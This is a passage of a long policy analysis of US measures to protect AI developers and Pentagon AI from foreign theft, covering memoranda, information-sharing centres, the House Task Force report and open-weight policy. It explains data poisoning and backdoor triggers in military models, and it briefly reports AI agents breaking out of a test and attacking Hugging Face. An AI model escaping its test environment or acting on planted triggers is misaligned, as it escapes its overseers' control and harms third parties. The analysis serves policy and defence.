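The sentence in the House report makes the 2024 memorandum sound stronger than its public text. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain the fruits of American AI research. He listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking as their usual methods. He gave officials 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would improve the detection of foreign threats to AI and chip companies, but he did not declare a new top priority.

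The memorandum's section on foreign intelligence threats makes it government policy to protect American AI research and to assist private organisations "as necessary". A classified annex may have contained more. The White House described the memorandum in firmer terms when it published it, and the House Task Force apparently followed that description. Press accounts also stressed help for companies. Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*, for example, reported that agencies would have to make sure the AI industry could get relevant counterintelligence information.

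The 90 days ended on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office. Officials had until 22 April to list the weak points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors might exploit. Both tasks therefore passed to Trump's appointees, and the results would normally be secret. The memorandum stayed formally in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded it and its associated guidance.

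| Subject | October 2024 memorandum | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' operations against American AI companies | Review of intelligence priorities within 90 days | No public instruction on priorities |
| Help for companies | Government assistance "as necessary" | Partnerships with willing companies within 120 days |
| Supply chain | List of weak points within 180 days | Help with data centre security, as an option in the partnerships |
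| Foreign investors | Reviews of foreign investments to consider access to training techniques and other AI secrets | No instruction |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Classified tests of how far models can help with cyberattacks | Partnerships with companies to secure their AI |

The 2026 memorandum is much more specific about help for companies. It allows agencies to share threat intelligence with them, run joint test attacks on AI systems to find weaknesses, help vet staff, and support security research that companies cannot do alone. Agencies may also give technical support similar to what defence contractors receive. The NSA already offers many of those contractors free services, such as blocking connections to websites that it knows hackers use. The list is broad, but agencies can choose which kinds of help to offer, and companies do not have to accept any of them.

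The memorandum also names distillation as a threat. Two months earlier, the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation attacks, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

In the new text, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. This is close to what the senators encouraged in 2024, but it covers what rivals are building, not whom they are stealing from. The priority described in the House report therefore no longer has a public basis, though it may survive in secret because Trump also ordered a classified annex. This matters because agencies cannot share threat intelligence with companies unless someone collects it.

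### The NSA's centre and the playbooks

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in September 2023. In April 2024, a month before the Senate roadmap, the centre published advice with CISA, the FBI and allied governments on running AI systems securely. The advice included isolating the storage that holds the model weights and hardening the interfaces that staff use to access them. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that run models built by someone else, so a frontier developer with a good security team would have learned little from it.

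In June 2025 House members from both parties proposed a more ambitious document, an "AI Security Playbook", in the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. The NSA's centre would have to identify weaknesses in advanced data centres and at leading developers, work out which components or insights would most help an adversary, and set out ways to detect and prevent theft. It would also consider what level of security would require substantial government involvement, including a hypothetical project in a highly secure government facility. That would give Congress an official answer to a question that Aschenbrenner and the US-China commission had raised in 2024. The bill would not impose duties on companies, so its value would depend on whether the centre could find out how developers actually protect their systems. The June 2026 memorandum gave the centre related work but did not mention the playbook.

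In January 2025, six days before Biden left office, CISA (2025) had already published a narrower playbook, with voluntary procedures for sharing information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It explains how a company can send a report, what legal protections cover the report and what the agency will do with it. An AI company that finds an intruder can follow these steps or keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023.

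### The AI Action Plan and the unfinished ISAC

The senators had asked only whether an AI-focused ISAC was needed. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called on the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director to establish an AI-ISAC. It separately called on defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers to protect the developers' innovations from hackers and insiders. The partnerships in the June 2026 memorandum are a firmer version of this second call, with a deadline.

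The AI-ISAC would cover a technology, whereas the existing centres each cover a sector. Its stated purpose was to spread information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", such as banks, hospitals and power companies. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would probably help AI companies exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses to phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in AI models. In this design, AI companies largely supply warnings to others. They might also learn who was trying to steal from them, but only if the centre's founders included that in its work.

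On 3 February 2026, more than six months after the plan, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo on the centre was still circulating among agencies and that he had no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not later feel they needed to create "a separate, parallel group". He called the effort an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

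A private group had already taken the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a launch webinar for 23 October 2025 and said the group would monitor threats from the sea floor to space. The group is separate from the government's centre, and there is no public sign that the government's centre has opened since February 2026.

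The government did move quickly on software flaws. The June 2026 order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI models discover, and by mid-July the White House had announced a group to bring AI developers and essential services together, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, takes in reports of flaws, checks that they are real, removes duplicates and passes them to the software's makers for repair. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it and that companies join voluntarily. AI companies benefit from these repairs as any software user does, but Gold Eagle does not identify their attackers.

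In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs the ISAC for state and local governments, announced a pilot with OpenAI to test how AI could improve members' defences. CISA stopped funding that ISAC in 2025, so it had to start charging its members. An AI-ISAC that relies on federal funding could face the same problem.

### Help and reporting in late 2026

The agencies had until 3 October 2026 to set up their partnerships with AI companies. Spy agencies seldom publish details of such work, so outsiders cannot easily tell which companies have joined or whether the help is useful. The September warning about distillation suggests that the NSA, the FBI and CISA were at least working on the threat the memorandum had named. But in July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology,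 according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That was about six weeks after Trump signed the memorandum, too soon to judge its effect.

On 4 October Trump announced the task force that Clayton chairs, the Super Intelligence Force, which will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. A single point of contact could save a company from dealing with several agencies at once. But the announcement did not mention CISA, the agency with the most experience of this work outside the spy services (Geller 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group, which experts thought could hinder its work with infrastructure operators (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its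 AI task force*). CISA's absence matters less for protecting AI companies from foreign spies, since the NSA and the FBI hold most of the relevant intelligence.

The task force is also working on incident reporting. At its 12 November meeting, its vice chair, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Incident reporting was urgent because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and in some cases only after outside researchers had found them.

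Standards written to address runaway AI agents may not require a company to report that a person has stolen its research. A separate CISA regulation on cyber incidents, still unfinished in February, might cover some thefts by hackers if its final text includes AI developers. The regulation would do little about an employee who copies files he is allowed to read.

The task force also discussed ways to let infrastructure companies report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. AI companies have the same fear. A 2015 law eases it, but that law expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

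## Protection of military and federal AI in the House report

The House Task Force's discussion of AI security is mostly about securing the AI that the government itself uses. Its 273-page report sets out the regulatory standards and congressional actions that its members thought necessary, according to Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*. ASME's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report* lists the guiding principles the members adopted, which include "Empower Government with AI" and keeping a sectoral structure of regulation, in which the agency that already oversees a field also handles AI in that field.

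The sectoral principle works well for banks and hospitals, which have regulators, but a frontier AI developer has no regulator of its own, so nobody is clearly responsible for its security. The Task Force's national security chapter is mainly about the Department of Defense, the largest user of AI in that field. The newsletter From the New World described the chapter as an account of how the department had developed and adopted AI.

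### Attacks on models the Pentagon uses

In "AI Algorithm and Model Protection", the subsection of the chapter that sounds most like lab security, the Task Force discussed adversaries who manipulate the department's deployed models, poison the data behind them or exploit weaknesses in their supply chain. These attackers want a model to fail its user, unlike a thief who copies a company's weights to get a working model.

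An attacker manipulates a model by changing its input. If an Army drone uses a vision model to find tanks, for example, an enemy crew could cover its tank with panels printed with a pattern that makes the model mistake it for a lorry. The crew would not have broken into any computer or copied any weights, so a locked server room would not stop it. The Army would do better to test the model against such patterns and have a person or a radar check its reports.

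It is uncertain how well these tricks work in the field. Researchers have made a sweater with a swirling pattern that hides its wearer from object-recognition software, but it generally fails against real surveillance. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, noted in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI. The agency's SABER programme is meant to provide better evidence. Its team will assess autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare*.

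DARPA's caveat also suggests why the Pentagon should care about theft. A foreign army that stole the drone model's weights would have much the same access as the laboratory researchers. It could try thousands of patterns on its own copy until one worked, without the Pentagon seeing the attempts. An army can sometimes find a useful pattern by practising on a similar model, but having the weights would make this easier.

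Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An adversary feeds the model rigged data to alter its decisions, according to Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019). A National Academies study of how the Air Force should test AI calls "backdoor" attacks particularly insidious. The attacker alters some training examples but leaves their labels correct, then uses a trigger during a real mission to mislead the model.

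For example, the Air Force might train a model to tell missile launchers from ordinary trucks in satellite images, some of which it buys from outside suppliers. An adversary slips pictures of trucks, altered to show a small white cross on the roof, into the purchased images. The pictures are correctly labeled "truck", so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong, but the model learns to treat the cross as a sign of a truck. It passes its tests because none of the test pictures shows a launcher with a cross. In wartime, the adversary paints crosses on its launchers so that the model mistakes them for trucks.

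Limits on how fast data can leave a network, which RAND recommended to protect model weights from theft, would not affect a poisoner, who puts information into a company instead of taking it out. To guard against poisoning, the Air Force would need to know where each picture came from and have its own testers look for triggers.

A supply-chain attacker tampers with something the department or its contractors bring in from outside. For example, a Navy contractor might build a maintenance assistant on a free model from a public website. Some model files can contain instructions that run when a computer opens them, and a spy could upload such a file under a name that resembles the real developer's. Opening the file would give the spy access to the contractor's network. The real developer would lose nothing, since anyone can already download its model. The contractor could catch the fake by checking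 the file's digital signature.

The department can also lose models to theft. A drone that crashes behind enemy lines may carry its AI model's weights, and Military & Aerospace Electronics lists model stealing alongside poisoning and deceptive patches. The military can encrypt or erase the weights on its own drones, but this would not change how AI companies guard their servers.

### Controls over the life of a model

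The Task Force reported that the Department of Defense planned to apply security controls throughout a model's life. Seven months later, the department issued the second version of its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which adapts its general cyber risk management procedure for AI. Under that procedure, officials rate the harm a breach would cause and choose protections to match. Assessors check the protections, a senior official decides whether the system may operate, and staff monitor it afterwards.

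For the launcher-spotting model, these controls might begin with a record of every image supplier. Testers could then look for triggers, and staff could confirm before each update that nobody had altered the weights. When the Air Force replaced the model, it would delete the old copies. The procedure is binding because a system cannot go into service without the senior official's approval.

The official has much less influence over what happened before the model arrived. A company that sells the Pentagon a finished commercial model has already gathered the data and trained the model on its own machines. Testers can try to provoke bad behaviour, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor if they do not know what triggers it. They depend on the developer's data records and its ability to keep intruders out of the training process.

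The Pentagon therefore has a military reason to care about security inside AI companies, even if no one steals a model. The chain of custody and the two-party control that Anthropic proposed in 2023 would both make tampering harder. The chapter does not recommend that developers adopt either measure.

### The passages closest to company security

The Task Force recognised that the Pentagon no longer builds much of the AI it wants, and wrote that development outside the department "limits DOD's ability to protect the technology from adversaries". When the Pentagon commissioned its first stealth aircraft, it paid for the design, classified it and required the contractor's staff to have clearances. Commercial AI products already exist when the department orders them, and it is only one of many customers.

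The Task Force also considered it extremely difficult to stop adversaries from acquiring dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, once it is widely used. This view is reasonable for published software and commercial services available worldwide, but less convincing for the unreleased weights of a frontier model, which may exist in only a few places. A company can protect the weights for a time, although rivals may eventually build a similar model.

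In 2026, Anthropic withheld its powerful Mythos Preview model from public release, citing cybersecurity risks and possible misuse, while the National Security Agency reportedly received access to it, according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves towards autonomous warfare*. Withholding a dual-use model can keep it out of wide use, but adversaries could still obtain it by stealing the weights.

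The Task Force's third relevant point was that industry must protect data and algorithms that matter to defence. This comes closest to a statement about lab security, but the Task Force did not say which companies it meant, how well they should protect this material or who would check. Defence contractors already had to report cyber incidents affecting sensitive government information within 72 hours, but this requirement, like CMMC, generally does not cover a developer's own research.

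The Pentagon's own auditors had already found that organisations with a duty to protect government information do not always protect it well. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) examined whether parts of the department had put security controls on their AI data and technology. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *Pentagon watchdog finds military's AI data and technologies at risk*, neither those parts of the department nor their contractors had adequate controls to keep unauthorised people out of the networks supporting AI projects. The audit was more than four years old when the Task Force reported, and the department and its contractors may have fixed the faults. But it covered contractors working directly for the Pentagon, which has far more power over them than over a company that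 sells chatbots to the public.

S. 4656, a later bill introduced in the current U.S. Congress, lists incidents that call for notice to the Pentagon. The last item covers any incident where the Secretary decides that timely notice is necessary to protect national security or the department's operations. The bill also defines frontier AI models. The theft of a frontier model's weights could fall under the last item, but only if the Secretary decided that it did.

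The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about who decides how the military uses a model, which is separate from whether a spy can copy it. Anthropic refused to ease its limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use AI tools for all lawful purposes. A retired general writing in Fortune (2026) argued that control over how the military uses AI matters above all in the AI arms race.

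### The chapter's four recommendations

The Task Force ended the chapter with four recommendations to Congress. None addresses theft from AI companies, although Congress could have taken up the subject under three of them.

| Recommendation | What it concerns | How Congress could have extended it to theft |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of AI for national security | Hearings and other scrutiny of the military's AI | Ask whether the Pentagon's suppliers protect their models |
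| Training | More AI training for Defense Department staff | Teach contracting officers to judge a developer's security |
| Autonomous weapons | Continued scrutiny of the Pentagon's policy | No obvious way |
| International cooperation | Work with other countries on military uses of AI | Agree with allies on how companies should guard model copies held abroad |

Oversight was the Task Force's best opportunity to address the security of AI suppliers. The Washington Times reported that the Task Force wanted the House Armed Services Committee to take the lead in holding hearings. That committee and its Senate counterpart draft the annual defence bill, and a year after the House report, Congress used Section 1513 of that bill to order the Pentagon to create a security framework for AI suppliers. The committee was therefore a suitable choice, but the Task Force had not asked it to examine supplier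 security.

The recommendation on autonomous weapons concerns a Pentagon policy that requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. International cooperation also focuses on conduct. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries have endorsed. Following both policies would not stop a foreign spy service from copying the models of a government's suppliers.

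The Task Force's choice of witnesses may help explain the gap. Appendix II lists only two organisations as national security witnesses, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Both use AI, and their officials could naturally describe what their own staff needed. No AI company appears under that heading, and neither does the FBI, which investigates cases like Linwei Ding's. Experts may still have raised theft in sessions on other subjects.

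Some members clearly cared about related problems. Bill Foster, listed as a member in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), later pressed Nvidia on whether it could track its chips. Lieu, the co-chair, called the report "only the first step" and acknowledged that AI was changing too quickly for the members to know everything they had missed. That is a fair defence of a broad first report, though the Ding indictment and the intrusion at OpenAI were already public.

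### Cybersecurity of federal systems

In its chapter on government use of AI, the Task Force recommended that the government improve the cybersecurity of federal systems, including federal AI systems. The Professional Services Council's summary, *Bipartisan House Task Force Releases AI Report*, lists this recommendation alongside proposals for AI standards in the federal government and for guidelines from NIST.

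Under the recommendation, if doctors at a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital used a model to summarise patients' records, the department would have to keep hackers from reading the records or changing the summaries. A false summary could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. A 2014 law already required agencies to secure their systems, including those that contractors run for them, so the recommendation would mostly strengthen an existing general duty.

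Federal rules can protect a developer's weights as a side effect. Agencies usually buy online services through the FedRAMP programme, which reviews a cloud service's security before agencies put their data on it. The machines that run a model for an agency must hold its weights, so protecting those machines also helps protect that copy of the weights. The review does not cover the separate machines where the company trains its next model, or the forum where its researchers discuss their results.

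This side effect is also limited because a model is only as safe from theft as its least protected copy. If a developer keeps one copy in a carefully guarded government cloud and five in ordinary commercial data centres, a thief will try the commercial ones, and could steal the model without reaching the government's data.

### The senators' line on leaked secrets

The Senate roadmap's line on models that inadvertently leak or reconstruct classified information also protects the government's own secrets, which could escape through a company's model. The senators addressed it to the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, which they wanted to work with commercial developers.

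A model can leak secrets from its training data. If a contractor carelessly included a classified report, the model might later repeat passages to an unauthorized user. An attacker can also probe a model to work out what data its developer trained it on, which Nextgov calls an inference attack. Developers can reduce the risk by removing sensitive documents before training. Agencies can keep models that handle secrets on isolated networks, as American intelligence agencies have done with a version of GPT-4 since 2024.

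Reconstruction is harder to prevent, because the model may never have seen a secret document. Suppose someone asks when a certain submarine will be out of service. The model combines shipyard job advertisements, local news and old photographs, and produces a repair schedule that the Navy treats as classified. Howard Morland did something similar with the hydrogen bomb. A developer cannot filter out such an answer without knowing it is secret, and officials cannot simply give uncleared engineers a list of secrets.

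Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration partly worked around this problem in 2025. The agency prepared a list of warning signs that it could share with the company's staff, and the company used it to build a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported about 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests. Many harmless questions about reactors or medicine resemble dangerous ones, so even a small error rate could block a lot of honest users.

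The senators' line and the House subsection are both based on the government's interests, but the senators' line directly involves commercial developers. Officials who helped a developer remove secrets from its training data would learn how the company stores that data and who can access it. They might notice weak security, though the senators did not ask them to look for it.

If a model has learned classified information, stealing its weights could also leak that information. The weights may hold traces of it, and a thief could question the model indefinitely without the filters that would stop an ordinary user. The government would normally treat such a model as classified and guard it accordingly. The word "inadvertently" limits the Senate roadmap's line to accidental disclosure to users, so the line would not have required protection against such theft.

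## Open models and research security

Some developers publish their model weights and so have no need to guard them. On 18 July 2023, four months after LLaMA leaked, Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The licence forbade some uses and required the very largest companies to ask permission, but Meta no longer tried to keep the weights from the general public.

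Locked rooms, two-party control and limits on outgoing data cannot protect a model whose weights anyone can download. A government can encourage companies to publish some models and require them to guard others, but it cannot sensibly do both for the same model. OpenAI, for instance, published two open-weight models in August 2025 and kept its stronger ones closed.

### What a developer gives up

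President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study the choice. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's policy office for telecoms and the internet, did the study and received 332 public comments. It published its report on 30 July 2024, after the Senate roadmap and before the House report.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes three consequences of publishing weights. First, anyone can adapt the model with far less money, computing and skill than training a new one takes, and the same process can remove its safeguards. Second, the developer can no longer monitor its users or withdraw the model. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host, so no website could have withdrawn it. Third, users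 can run the model on their own computers, so a hospital can use it on patients' records without sending them to the developer.

Someone who steals a copy of a model gains the same freedom. Publishing the model gives that freedom to everyone, including researchers who look for its faults and engineers who use it to build defences.

Developers can also choose something between closed and fully open, and what remains for a spy to steal depends on the choice.

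| Release choice | What outsiders get | What a spy could still steal |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company only | Nothing | Weights, training methods and data |
| App or software interface | The model's answers | The same, and he can copy some of the model's skill by distillation |
| Access for vetted researchers | Sometimes the weights, for a few people | Weights, possibly from the researchers' machines, and methods |
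| Published weights | A copy to run and change | Training methods, data and unpublished models |
| Published weights, code and data | Most of what they need to rebuild the model | Unpublished work |

An open-weight developer therefore still has secrets. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum would have hurt such a company too.

Open models also limit how much a company gains by guarding a closed one. If open models match the best closed models after twelve months, and a thief needs three months to copy a new closed model and put it to use, the theft puts him nine months ahead of people who wait for an open model. That lead could matter a great deal in a war but very little in an ordinary market. NTIA expected open models to reach similar performance "within months or years", and recommended that the government measure the lag.

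### The senators' question and the Commerce Department's answer

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked committees to investigate the policy implications of different release choices, from closed to fully open-source models, but took no side. Its forums had included people with strong views on the question. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the site where many people download open models, attended the first. The second included Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, which publishes its models, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

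The roadmap's request for study was reasonable in May 2024, since NTIA was still working on its report. But the request is hard to reconcile with the roadmap's passage on classifying any AI system that would be a grave danger if an adversary acquired it. Adversaries can acquire any published model, and the senators did not say whether a developer could publish one while officials were still deciding whether to classify it. Two months before the roadmap, Gladstone AI's plan had urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights.

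NTIA approached the problem through "marginal risk", the extra danger that comes from publishing weights. In its analysis, a risk had to meet three conditions to count:

- It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines.
- Future open models would add to it, beyond what already published models make possible.

Help with writing fraudulent emails would probably not meet this test, because closed models and older open ones already provide it. Help that guided a novice through making a virus would meet it if no search engine or published model could provide the same. In 2024 NTIA found that no model available at the time, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did.

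NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were justified or to rule them out for the future. In a summary published the same day, NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks but "refrain from restricting" the weights of systems then available. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access or take other steps if a model crossed them.

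NTIA acknowledged that this plan could act too late, because proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its release, when nobody can recall the weights. Its partial answer was to watch the leading closed models, whose abilities tend to appear later in open ones. That works only if officials know what the closed models can do, but developers' duty to report their safety test results ended less than six months after NTIA's report. Officials also needed a better way to decide which models to watch. The definition in Biden's order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA noted that many capable open models had fewer than ten billion.

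### The House finding

The House Task Force reached much the same position in December 2024. It found that open models encourage innovation and competition, and that there was "limited evidence that open models should be restricted". The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI* says the main worry about open systems is manipulation by malicious people. The Task Force wanted Congress to focus on demonstrable harms, evaluate the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and keep monitoring open models.

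Waiting for demonstrable harm is a suitable rule for products that a company can withdraw, but a riskier one for others. The Task Force could reply that a ban would certainly harm universities and small companies, while the danger was still speculative. Its separate recommendation on weapons threats also partly answered the objection, because officials can test for those threats before anyone is hurt.

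In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's open Llama model into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta said its licence forbade military use, but it could not withdraw the copy. A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

The case shows that licence terms do not stop a foreign army from using a model. It is weaker evidence that the model gave China much help. The researchers used a small, ageing model, and by then Chinese companies were publishing strong models of their own, which the army could use regardless of what Congress did about American ones.

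### Open models in federal policy since 2025

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration went beyond monitoring and told agencies to encourage open models, while leaving the decision to publish with the developer.

On 4 August 2026 the White House showed AI companies its framework for the voluntary reviews set up by the June order. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework left out open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an account by China's state news agency of American press reports, says the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. An open model that made a breakthrough might be reviewed later.

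The exemption spares smaller developers the cost of a review, and it is easy to defend while American open models trail the closed ones. But a review before release is most useful for open models, because their release can't be undone. If OpenAI finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can switch the model off. If officials wait for an open model to show a breakthrough, people may already have downloaded it.

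Official support for open models has limits. A White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security does not include open-weight AI, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026). In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

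In 2024 the worry had been that China would use American weights, but on 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported jointly that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use in the American economy. The committees found that companies used them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States had no competitive alternative. Examples from the investigation in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* include Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which built its main coding model on one from China's Moonshot AI.

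The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, distillation undermines efforts to protect American models in a way that ordinary theft does not. A spy agency would keep a stolen model to itself, whereas a Chinese company that distils an American model and publishes the result gives some of the original's capabilities to everyone, including criminals. The Chinese company also wins customers from the company it copied.

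The two Republican chairmen compared Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a House committee warned against it in 2012. The comparison is imperfect because a company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without any connection to China, so nobody abroad can switch it off or read its traffic. The better argument for caution is the committees' warning that ordinary tests might miss differences in how the models behave. Their 12 recommendations included a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work.

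The administration has not restricted private use of the models. It has considered making companies disclose that use on their websites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese, though that ranking probably overstates their share because many customers buy from American developers directly. The two Republican chairmen have little time to press for more, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and the chairmen will lose their posts in January.

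Leading developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust suits when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection only to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

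But the same companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. Publishing the weights makes this easier. Someone who uses a company's service to copy its model sees mainly the words it returns, and the company can close their account. With the weights, they can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which teaches their own model more per question, and they can ask as many questions as their computers allow. The published model would therefore have to be good enough to attract users away from Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and far enough behind the developer's best to give little away. The Manhattan Institute concedes that this range is narrow.

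### Openness in research

The House Task Force warned that a closed AI research ecosystem could limit American competitiveness, but it wanted openness balanced against intellectual property, safety and national security. Its research recommendations mainly concern funding, shared computing and data, bringing university inventions to market, and technical standards.

The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, shows both the benefit and the drawback of publishing research. Google researchers published it in 2017, and the whole field built on it, including OpenAI, which then released a hugely popular product before Google did. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Companies have good reason to withhold such details, but if they all do, students and small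 firms lose much of what they used to learn from, and outsiders find it harder to check the companies' claims.

Openness also brings foreign work to the United States. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 reasoning model, and American researchers were soon using it. But a policy of balancing openness and security does not specify who decides. In practice each company decides for its own research, and it has little reason to weigh the country's interests against its own.

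The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group raised research security when it asked committees to develop legislation to set up or join international AI research institutes with like-minded countries, "giving due consideration to the potential threats to research security and intellectual property". Staff at such an institute would share data, computers and perhaps unpublished models, but several governments would have vetted them to different standards, and a spy would target the least careful partner. The senators did not say what due consideration should involve.

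The senators also wanted trade agreements to protect against "the forced transfer of American technology". A government forces a transfer when it requires a foreign company to hand over know-how to enter its market, for example through a compulsory joint venture with a local firm. An AI developer might have to put a copy of its weights on a local partner's servers. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada already bars the three governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale. Weights are not source code in the usual sense, so a new agreement would need to name them. The senators' request went against recent policy, because in October 2023 the Biden administration had withdrawn its support for source-code protections in World Trade Organization talks.

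### Why university rules do not reach AI companies

Universities that take federal research money already have to follow research-security rules, which aim to stop foreign governments from secretly buying influence over scientists. Most of these rules come from NSPM-33, a memorandum President Trump signed in January 2021, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

| Who must comply | What the rules require |
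|---|---|
| Senior researchers on federal grants | Disclose other funding, foreign posts and membership of foreign talent programmes |
| The same researchers | Stay out of "malign" talent programmes, chiefly those of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that pay for improper transfers of research |
| Researchers applying for grants | Complete research-security training |
| Institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding | Run a security programme covering computers, foreign travel, training and export controls |
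| Universities in the federal student aid system | Report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more a year |

Enforcing the rules has exposed some violations but has also led to mistakes. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal officials about his part in a Chinese talent programme. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, with hiding Chinese connections, then dropped the case a year later after learning that his funder had not required him to disclose them. Many scientists of Chinese origin concluded that ordinary collaboration could ruin them, a serious problem for the United States, which depends on foreign-born researchers.

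Linwei Ding's application to a Shanghai talent plan resembles the behaviour these rules address. A professor on a federal grant who joined such a programme would have had to tell the funding agency, and might have had to leave the programme or give up the grant. Ding worked on Google's own projects, so only Google's policies and the general law applied to him.

The research security rules are conditions of federal funding, so they do not apply to a developer that pays for its own research. If the developer wins a federal research grant, the disclosure duties cover the people on that project but not its main training work. To go further, Congress would need a new law or a condition in some other agreement, such as the defence contracts that Section 1513 uses.

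Extending the university rules would give AI companies only part of what they need. The rules might reveal an engineer's undisclosed foreign employer, but they do not require a laboratory to keep its results secret. Under a 1985 directive by President Reagan, still in force, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification where national security requires control. University research security developed around the expectation that scientists will publish. A frontier developer would still have to decide for itself which findings to withhold and how to stop its staff from taking them elsewhere.

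## How specific the recommendations were

A senator who wants to turn a recommendation into law has to supply whatever its authors left out. If they left out little, her staff can start drafting that week. If they left out nearly everything, she has to hold hearings, choose between rival ideas and win colleagues over, much as she would have done without the recommendation. Eight questions give a rough measure of how much work the authors left to her:

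1. What do they want to protect?
2. From whom, or from what kind of attack?
3. What should someone do to protect it?
4. Who has to do it?
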